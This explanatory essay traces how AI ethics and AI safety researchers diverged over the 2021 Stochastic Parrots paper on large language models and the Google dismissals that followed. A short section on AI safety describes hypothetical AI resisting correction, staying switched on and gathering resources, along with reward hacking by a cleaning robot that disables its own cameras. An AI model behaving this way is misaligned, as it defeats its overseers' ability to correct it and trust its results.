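# Why the AI safety community kept apart from the AI ethics critique of large language models

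## Two research communities before the dispute over large language models

AI ethics researchers study the harms of existing AI systems, such as biased decisions, exploited workers and companies that are not held accountable for their products. AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable AI systems under human control and prevent a catastrophe. Between 2020 and 2022, some AI ethics researchers argued publicly that technology companies should not simply keep making language models larger, and two of them lost their jobs at Google. AI safety researchers had their own fears about powerful AI, but most of them did not join the protest. The two groups had separate origins, and by 2020 they had separate meeting places and funders.

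### Language models and scaling

A language model is a program trained on a large body of writing to estimate how likely each possible word is to come next in a passage (some models fill a gap in the middle instead). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper at the centre of the dispute, traces the idea to a 1949 proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon. A program that can predict the next word can also write, by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the passage.

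Modern language models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the software compares each prediction with the word that came next and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts about the world. The model's abilities are stored in its parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size.

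The number of parameters in language models rose very fast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists models with 100 million and then 300 million parameters in 2018, 1.5 billion in 2019 (OpenAI's GPT-2), then 8 billion, 11 billion and, in 2020, 17 billion. The paper's own model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion, 1,750 times the first 2018 figure. It was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to the AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field.

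Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, more training data and more computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI a reason to believe in it. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually came next. When neither data nor computing power held a model back, its loss L followed a simple curve in the number of parameters N:

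L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the model's vocabulary. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text to keep the full benefit. The arrangement of the network's layers hardly affected the loss. Kaplan and his co-authors saw no bend at the upper end of the curve, though they noted that it had to flatten eventually.

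GPT-3 showed the practical benefit of larger models more clearly than the 5% drop in loss from doubling the parameters. Until then, developers who wanted a model to do a new task usually had to retrain it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction and a few dozen worked examples into the model's input and left its parameters unchanged. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA correctly this way, the best result at the time for a system that didn't look anything up. It still struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. As the AI Index pointed out, GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to pick up a task from a few examples, so increasing the model's size seemed to have produced a new skill as well as better scores. The GPT-3 paper also discusses misuse, bias and energy use, which critics would soon press much harder.

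### AI ethics around 2020

AI ethics grew partly out of technical work on bias in algorithms and partly out of the humanities and social sciences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, which examines how power works through institutions, to applied ethics, and to science and technology studies, which treats technology as a social product. By 2016 there were striking examples of biased algorithms. The American news organisation ProPublica reported that software used across the United States to predict future criminals was biased against Black people. Computer scientists found that word2vec, a popular tool for turning words into numbers, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

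Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, cite both findings and add one that became a landmark. Joy Buolamwini, at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The standard collections of test photographs were of little use because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose because many of those countries' legislators are women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then divided into a lighter and a darker half.

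| Errors in guessing gender | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall accuracy could have called its gender classifier ready for sale. But darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of the mistakes. Portraits from African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap by looking separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, consistent and varied in skin type. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They could not determine the cause. It might have been skin colour itself, or facial features and styles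 of dress that were rare in the companies' training photographs, which the companies had not disclosed.

The audit is a good example of how the field worked. The researchers tested a product already on the market from outside the companies that sold it, broke down the errors by the group of people affected, and published the companies' names. They asked companies to report accuracy for each group and to close the gaps.

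They presented it in New York in February 2018, at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The conference grew out of a smaller workshop on machine learning, according to the trade site Biometric Update's article *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency*. It sold out with 450 attendees, according to the next year's call for papers on the SIGCIS mailing list. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, ran it from 2019. For the third conference, ACM FAT* 2020 in Barcelona, the organisers appointed separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law. They renamed the conference ACM FAccT immediately afterwards.

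Members of the FAccT community also criticised their own field. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, reviewed the papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that mathematical work on fairness in machine learning had crowded out work on policy and governance. They also wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, but only 60 replied, so the answers are weak evidence about the membership as a whole. Three quarters of those who replied claimed expertise in science or engineering and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. Two thirds of those who gave their politics chose "liberal", and none chose conservative or libertarian.

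Several were uneasy, with some reason, about the conference's ties to industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compared technology companies' research funding with that of tobacco firms, reported that Google had sponsored the conference in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three. The organisers pooled sponsors' money in a general fund and gave sponsors no say over the programme.

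### AI safety around 2020

AI safety began with a worry about machines that did not yet exist. Its best-known early thinkers were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) considers Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* the modern classic of the field.

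Its case rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that nearly every final goal gives a capable machine the same intermediate goals of staying switched on, acquiring resources, and keeping its final goal from being changed. Together, they suggest that a machine far more capable than people, with a goal even slightly wrong, might resist correction and succeed. This would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue the goals that people intend. None of this came from experiments, and Häggström, who finds the argument persuasive, concedes that it is not a mathematical theorem.

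Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the field something to test. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer has one objective in mind and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected, and they sorted the open problems into five kinds, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example:

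- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects).
- If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it switches off its own cameras (reward hacking).
- It should keep a stray phone and bin a sweet wrapper, but its owners cannot check every such decision (scalable oversight).
- While trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration).
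- Habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The six avoided Bostrom's scenarios, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They described the work of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as more philosophical than their own, with little application so far to modern machine learning. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combined the two strands. It defined AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and treated the 2016 list of robot accidents as the field's landmark paper.

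By 2020 both OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, employed people to work on such problems. DeepMind's researchers had built AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one of them, a program has to reach its destination without doing anything it cannot undo. In 2017 researchers from the two laboratories had jointly trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose the better of two short video clips of its movements.

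Much of the funding for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members had embraced longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On that view, even a modest chance of human extinction outweighs most other problems. The movement's largest grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, was funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and also supported MIRI and the Oxford institute. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started in 2009, and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

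### Training, money and first questions

A paper submitted to FAccT had to pass reviewers who might be lawyers or sociologists. An author could post an essay on LessWrong the day it was finished, and readers who mostly shared the author's assumptions then voted and commented. Someone could easily spend years in one community without meeting anyone from the other. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) think that in many cases the communities talked past each other because they had never had a substantial exchange.

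The two communities differed in training, but the difference is easy to overstate, since most of the FAccT members who answered the survey were scientists or engineers. AI ethics had a larger share of people from law, sociology and the humanities, while AI safety leaned towards computer science, mathematics and the kind of philosophy that uses thought experiments. Both fields had ties to the technology industry. Google helped to pay for the ethics conference, a Facebook fortune helped to pay for much of the safety research, and both fields had leading members employed by technology companies.

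The two communities differed more deeply in the question each asked first. AI ethics researchers asked who a system was harming and who was responsible, while AI safety researchers asked whether a much more capable system would still do what its makers wanted. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a society whose old inequalities the system has absorbed. The face analysis programs fit either account. To a reader of the 2016 agenda, they look like a case of distributional shift, in which a system is given faces unlike those it was trained on. To Buolamwini and Gebru, they were also products that three companies sold without publishing how well they worked for different groups.

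The labels are rough, however. Bristow and colleagues object to both because longtermism is itself a position in ethics and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it misidentifies. Amodei and colleagues had named fairness, privacy and transparency as neighbouring problems and expected fruitful overlap. One of their examples of distributional shift was a language model that produces offensive text while confident that nothing is wrong with it. Some people worked on both sides, or tried to. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, aspired to do so for more than a decade, although by his own account he contributed mostly to safety. In Roytburg and Miller's count, 51% of authors with at least two papers on these subjects between 2020 and 2025 had used the vocabulary of both.

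The AI safety community also overlapped with the companies building the largest models. Dario Amodei, a joint lead author of the 2016 safety agenda, was at OpenAI by 2020 and co-wrote both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper.

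## The 2021 paper's case against ever-larger language models

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". By the time of the FAccT conference in March 2021, Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs in a dispute that began over the paper's publication, and a paper that would normally have interested mainly specialists had become international news.

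The paper contains no new experiments. Bender told UW News, her university's news service, that she and her three co-authors had surveyed research from many fields to find out what the dangers of ever-larger models might be (*Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks*, 2021). In *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the writer was puzzled by the fuss and called the paper "bland and uncontroversial". Other readers complained that it left out the benefits of language models. Bender answered in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* that most other work covered little besides the benefits, and that nobody can balance benefits against risks without knowing what a particular model is for.

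Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli researcher in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), endorsed most of the paper's content but rejected its title in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021). He wrote in January 2021 that a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce racist text, and that a debate about size might persuade people that small models are safe. The paper's call to stop making models bigger makes sense only if at least some of the harms grow with the model, so his objection is worth testing on each of its arguments.

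### Environmental and financial cost

Bender and colleagues began with the environment. They wanted researchers to count the electricity and emissions before deciding to train a model, and they took their main figures from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). One training procedure had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The procedure cost about $150,000 in computing time and improved a translation system by 0.1 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

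Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had no access to Google's records, so they had to estimate emissions. They ran several models on their own machines for up to a day each and sampled the power draw. They multiplied the average draw by the training time each model's developers had published, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity into carbon dioxide at the average rate for American power stations. They estimated that an ordinary training run of a 213-million-parameter translation model emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, or about 87 kilograms.

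The 284 tonnes were an estimate for a neural architecture search by Google researchers, in which a program tries out many possible network designs to find a better one. Developers run such a search once and can reuse the winning design for years. The resulting translation system was also far smaller than GPT-3, so neither of the paper's two headline figures came from a large language model.

The estimate was also badly wrong. In April 2021, a month after the conference, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the emissions of the search at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The Google team had used a small stand-in task for the search and scaled up only the designs it found, but Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program tried every design at full size. This mistake made their energy estimate 18.7 times too high, and Google's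 efficient chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of nearly five. The computing time behind the $150,000 figure was more accurate. Strubell and colleagues used 32,623 hours on Google's own chips, which almost exactly matches the corrected record of 200 chips running for 6.8 days.

Seven of the nine people who published the correction worked at Google. One was David So, who had led the architecture search, and another was Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who was a party to the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. They had an obvious interest in a low figure, but they also had the measurements. And they went on to publish a number that helped their critics. OpenAI had given them power readings for GPT-3, which took 10,000 chips, drawing 330 watts each, 14.8 days to train. With 10% added for the data centre's overheads and the average American rate of 0.429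 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the sum is:

Energy = 10,000 × 330 watts × 14.8 days × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 megawatt-hours

Emissions = 1,287 × 0.429 ≈ 552 tonnes

Training one language model once had therefore emitted nearly twice the discredited 284 tonnes, or about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. That total excludes all the earlier trial runs. The environmental harm that Bender and colleagues described was real, though they had chosen a poor example of it.

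The same study allows a direct check of Goldberg's claim that size and energy are separate matters.

| Model | Parameters | Share of the model active for each word | Electricity for training | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | 232 MWh | 96 t |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 86 MWh | 47 t |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 1,287 MWh | 552 t |
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | 24 MWh | 4.3 t |
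| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion | 0.10% | 179 MWh | 59 t |

Goldberg was right about parameter counts. Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used a seventh of the electricity, because it activated only a small part of its network for each word. Emissions also depended on location, since the share of carbon-free power varied five- to tenfold between places, even within one company. But a developer who follows OpenAI's scaling laws with an ordinary network adds text and computing power along with parameters, so each larger model uses more electricity. Bender and colleagues would have had a stronger case if their title had asked about computing power.

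The expense of large models also shuts people out. Bender told Tech Brew that when a whole field adopts one expensive method, anyone who lacks the computers or works on a language with too little written text is "just cut out". The best evidence is a case study by Strubell and colleagues of one of their group's own language programs. Renting the computers to train it once would have cost between $52 and $175. But developing it took 4,789 runs over 172 days, and renting computers for all of them would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. The researchers recommended publicly funded computing centres for universities, and the 2021 paper repeated the idea. This argument gets stronger as models need more computing power.

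Climate change reaches poor communities first, and Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or for the 800,000 people in Sudan affected by floods in 2020, to bear the environmental harm from ever-larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. That is a fair question at any scale, but it does little to show harm done by 2021, since 552 tonnes is what about 110 average people emit in a year. A better reason for concern is the paper's passing remark that running a popular model might use far more electricity than training it. Nvidia had estimated that running models made up 80–90% of the work.

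### Whose writing the models learned from

Bender and colleagues argued that Common Crawl, the archive of web pages from which GPT-3 mostly learned, does not represent everybody despite its size. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Some people are driven off the sites they use, as when Twitter suspended users who had received death threats but left the accounts that sent the threats alone. Others write in places that web crawlers rarely reach, such as blogs with few incoming links where older people discuss age discrimination.

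Then the developers filtered what was left. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep the pages that most resembled the pages linked from Reddit that had been used to train GPT-2. For another large collection, later used to train a model with more than a trillion parameters, the developers removed every page containing any of about 400 "dirty" words. Most were about sex, and a few were racial slurs or terms such as "swastika". One was "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter would also have removed pages written by and for gay people.

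The word list is the strongest evidence in this part of the paper because it was applied directly to the text and anyone could read it. The Reddit survey is weaker because Reddit's users chose the links but other people wrote most of the linked pages. Bender and colleagues also state that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. That may well be true, but they infer it from who takes part online and do not compare any collection of text with a survey of opinion.

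None of this shows that a larger collection is worse than a smaller one. Goldberg pointed out that arguing that size is not enough is different from arguing that size is bad. Gebru replied on social media that she and her co-authors had meant the size of the training data as well as the number of parameters. Goldberg answered that he still saw no reason to expect a large amount of good text to be worse than a small amount. He was right about the logic, but in practice developers can choose the contents of a small collection by hand, while for several hundred gigabytes they have to rely on automatic filters like the one that removed "twink".

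### Bias, social change and documentation debt

Other researchers had already found biases in the finished models. BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The text about mental illness that such models learn from overrepresents gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models showed more bias against people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups than their bias against each group separately would predict, a pattern like the one Gebru had helped to find in face analysis programs. GPT-2's training text included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had since banned.

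Testing a model for every such bias is hard. Researchers usually score a model's output with a second program, and one of these, Perspective API, rated sentences as more toxic merely because they mentioned certain minority groups. An auditor also has to know in advance which groups to test for, and most took their list from American discrimination law. People also disagree, sometimes sharply, about what counts as sexual harassment or abuse, so any test reflects somebody's opinion. These difficulties apply equally to models of any size.

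Language models can also fall behind social change, a problem Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". During the Black Lives Matter movement, for example, Wikipedia volunteers wrote more articles about police killings, wrote them faster, and went back to older cases to connect them. A model trained before such a change keeps the older descriptions and repeats them in every product built on it. Larger models make this harder to fix because they cost more to retrain, and Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain the biggest ones often enough to keep up. They conceded that a lighter update on newer text might work if people chose that text with care.

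"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is most original on documentation. It warns of documentation debt, which developers incur when their training data is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. If nobody knows what went into a model, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source, and the people it harms have nowhere to take a complaint. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. This argument depends more directly on size than any other in the paper, but on the amount of text rather than the number of parameters. The two don't always rise together. T5, with 11 billion parameters, was trained on 745 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3, with about sixteen times as many parameters, was trained on 570.

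Mark, a commenter on Goldberg's essay, made a similar case about the models themselves. He argued that if a model with only 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could work out how it functioned by brute force. They can't do that with billions of parameters, he said, and outsiders need several expensive processors just to run such a model. This is a good answer to Goldberg's claim that small models are just as hard to interpret.

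### Misdirected research effort

The fifth section of the paper argues that work on large language models took effort away from other research. After BERT beat earlier records on tests of language understanding, researchers rushed to apply it to every test available and to write harder ones. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences in their field since 2018 cited BERT. They considered much of this effort wasted. Other researchers had shown that the models lost their high scores on some of the tests when accidental clues were removed, and Bender had argued elsewhere that a program trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the languages that over a billion people use had little or no support in language technology.

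The finding about accidental clues was solid, but it covered only particular tests and models from 2018 and 2019, so it could not show that later models would fail in the same way. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few examples, which BERT could not, and the paper mentions this ability only in passing. The neglect of smaller languages is a better argument against scaling, because scaling needs more text than most languages have.

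### Fluent text that nobody answers for

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the paper's sixth section. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system that joins word forms according to how often they occur together in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". People interpret speech, and even a stranger's writing, by working out what the other person intends and already knows. They cannot help doing the same with a model's text, although no person wrote it. In one example, other researchers gave GPT-3 a short opening about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. GPT-3 continued in question-and-answer form with a long biography of the group's leader, full of dates, postings and battalions that a reader would naturally suppose somebody had checked.

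The harms follow from that trust. A model may repeat a stereotype, and readers may absorb it or be hurt by it. The model's text may end up on the web and be used to train the next model. If a company builds a model into a program that sorts job applications or search results, even the people using the program can't see the bias. Spammers, extremists and students writing term papers can produce large amounts of plausible text without caring whether it is true. Researchers had already got GPT-3 to write like a conspiracy theorist, and an extremist recruiter could use such text to fill a message board with imaginary supporters.

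The paper's most vivid case dates from 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's translation software had turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. He was harmed because somebody believed fluent output. But the software was a translation tool from a few years before the paper, and the error was in a single short phrase, so the case is evidence about trust in machines and only weak evidence about large models. The point about size rests instead on the reasoning that a bigger model writes longer and smoother passages, with fewer of the clumsy errors that would put a reader on guard.

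Privacy is the only risk for which the paper cites a measurement of the effect of model size. Researchers had extracted names and contact details from a language model by prompting it to repeat parts of its training text, and they could do this more easily with larger models than with smaller ones. Goldberg was therefore mistaken when he wrote that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size".

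His second objection was political. He thought the paper assumed that a good language model should describe the world as its authors would like it to be, and that their wishes were those of the American left. He argued that a model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse, and that historians, novelists and people who study political speech may need a model that reproduces how people really write. Replies appeared quickly. One commenter objected that the paper never demands a model without slurs, and its criticism of the list of 400 words supports this point. Mark pointed out that web text is not a neutral record of language and that models can amplify its biases. Another reader asked why people who held the much more common belief that bigger is better did not have to declare it as an opinion.

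Goldberg added a note the next day saying that the passage on harms might be a list of dangers for careful users to consider, and that in that case he had little objection to it. The wording favours this milder reading, since most of the passage takes the form "if a model produces such text, these harms may follow". But Bender and colleagues also recommended choosing training data to include groups that the web leaves out, which involves a judgement about which voices the training data should include. They acknowledged this when they called any definition of inappropriate speech political.

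### What the paper recommended

The recommendations are milder than the paper's reputation. Bender and colleagues asked researchers to do the following:

- Weigh the environmental and financial cost of a model before starting work, report it, and judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy.
- Choose training text deliberately, document it, and collect no more than they can document.
- Hold a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works backwards to the causes.
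- Find out who might use a model and who else it might affect, and consult those people early, when changing course is still easy.
- Spend more effort on understanding how models achieve their results, and on methods that do not need endless data.

Bender and colleagues also considered what would be lost if nobody built larger models. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which deaf people use for captions. They argued that there were other ways to improve captions, and that the largest models were too slow for live use. If large models proved essential, they suggested, developers might mark synthetic text with a hidden watermark, or governments might regulate the models' use.

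The paper is a little unclear about how far the field should turn away from larger models. One passage imagines what would happen if "the field backs off from the path of ever larger LMs" and advocates this. The conclusion asks researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". These passages are compatible only if backing off means putting less of the field's effort into size. The paper doesn't ask for a moratorium or set a limit on parameters or computing power. In the Tech Brew interview, Bender also praised OpenAI, which had the largest public model, for releasing GPT-3 slowly and thinking about its possible harms.

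The paper also did not discuss loss of control, the main fear of AI safety researchers. Every harm it describes comes from how people use or respond to a model, such as companies that deploy it carelessly, readers who believe it, or extremist recruiters who misuse it. The paper does not describe the model as having goals that could conflict with anyone's. Its strongest language comes near the end, where Bender and colleagues call work on imitating human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and warn of extreme harms to society. The danger they describe there is still that people will mistake a machine for a person.

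### Energy use in 2025 and 2026

When the paper appeared, Google's researchers could point to a study, cited by Patterson and colleagues in 2021, which found that data centres worldwide were using only 6% more energy than in 2010 although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Better equipment had offset nearly all of the growth. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that emissions from training would follow a similar course. They wrote that good practice could cut the energy for training up to 100 times, and that total emissions would fall if the whole field adopted it.

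Data centres' electricity use surged in 2025 despite shortages that held back building, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported that the growth could strain power grids. James (2026), in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*, puts the expected total for 2030 at about 945 terawatt-hours a year, close to Japan's current electricity use. That would be enough to train GPT-3 more than 730,000 times.

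These totals do not directly refute the 2022 forecast, because they include email, video and all the other work of data centres, while the forecast covered only training and depended on a condition that the field may not have met. But training was a small part of the problem, as the 2021 paper had suspected, and a forecast limited to it was falsely reassuring about the rest. Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, still raises the issue. In November 2026 she discussed the environmental damage from AI data centres on a podcast, and she does not think the centres are really necessary, according to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

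### The other warnings since 2021

The environmental warning has thus held up better than its supporting figure. The warning about cost has also held up. A few very rich companies build the strongest models, and no university could afford to train their equal. Researchers can download other capable models for free, which helps them study and adapt language models but gives them no say in how the leading ones are made. The companies with the strongest models also do not publish a full account of their training text, so the documentation debt has grown, and outsiders now find it harder to trace a bias to its source than they did with GPT-2.

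The paper's prediction that people would perceive a mind behind fluent text soon came true. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Bender's web page of press coverage, also called *Stochastic Parrots*, lists two articles from that month on the affair, including Wired's *LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap*. Soon afterwards, students began using chatbots for their essays on a much larger scale than the paper's brief mention of term papers suggested.

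Value-lock has been less of a problem than Bender and colleagues feared, at least in the form they described. They doubted that companies could afford to keep the largest models up to date, but the leading companies now release new versions several times a year, and many of their products search the web for recent information before answering. It is harder to check whether the updates reflect the language of small or poorly reported social movements.

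The paper's weakest warning was about wasted research. Bender and colleagues thought the work on large models might be leading the field "down the garden path", away from machines that could handle meaning. Much larger models of the same basic kind, given further training, now write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Research with those results was not a dead end, whether or not the models understand what they write.

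## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google on 2 December 2020, and Margaret Mitchell lost hers on 19 February 2021. The dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper led directly to Gebru's departure and only indirectly to Mitchell's. Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned.

### The order to withdraw the paper

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, though two other teams working on responsible AI attended, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a Wired investigation (Simonite, 2021). The same month Gebru asked Emily Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Gebru told both Google's communications department and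 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the project. Dean replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

Seven people wrote the paper, five of them at Google. Gebru submitted it to the company's internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. The authors sent it to the FAccT conference and heard no objection for six weeks.

On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia said that product leaders and others at Google had found the work unacceptable, but she was vague about why. She then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send her. Google later explained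 that managers had feared she would spread their comments around the company.

Bengio read the anonymous criticism to Gebru on Thanksgiving Day. According to her recollection and the notes she took at the time, the critics complained that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers the paper described. Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had retracted it or removed the names.

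Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab her team belonged to. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge faced any consequences for ignoring them, and to look for ways of putting pressure on Google from outside. She described the order to retract a paper as "silencing marginalized voices", but she didn't say what the paper was about or mention language models.

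On the evening of 2 December, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, adding that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

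### Whether she resigned, and whether the paper was poor

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and had said she would leave, on a date to be arranged, if Google refused them. Google, he wrote, was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a last day after her holiday.

The two versions hardly differ on the facts. Gebru did offer to leave, but her offer depended on Google's answer and allowed for a handover, and Google ended her employment immediately. Bengio knew nothing of any resignation. Vice reported that under California law, a worker who gives notice and is then let go immediately counts as fired. That rule may not fit Gebru's case exactly, because she had proposed agreeing on a date and had not named one, but "fired" is still the better description of what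 happened.

Dean also wrote that Gebru had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said its discussion of the environmental impact of large models left out later research on efficiency, and its discussion of bias left out recent work on reducing it.

The complaint about short notice is weak. On 7 December members of Gebru's team published figures showing that just under half of the papers in Google's approval process arrived with a day's notice or less, according to the BBC's *Thousands more back Dr Timnit Gebru over Google 'sacking'*. Reviewers approved 41% of papers after the deadline. The authors had also collected comments from 28 people before submitting, which the team described as unusually many, and Google had approved the paper.

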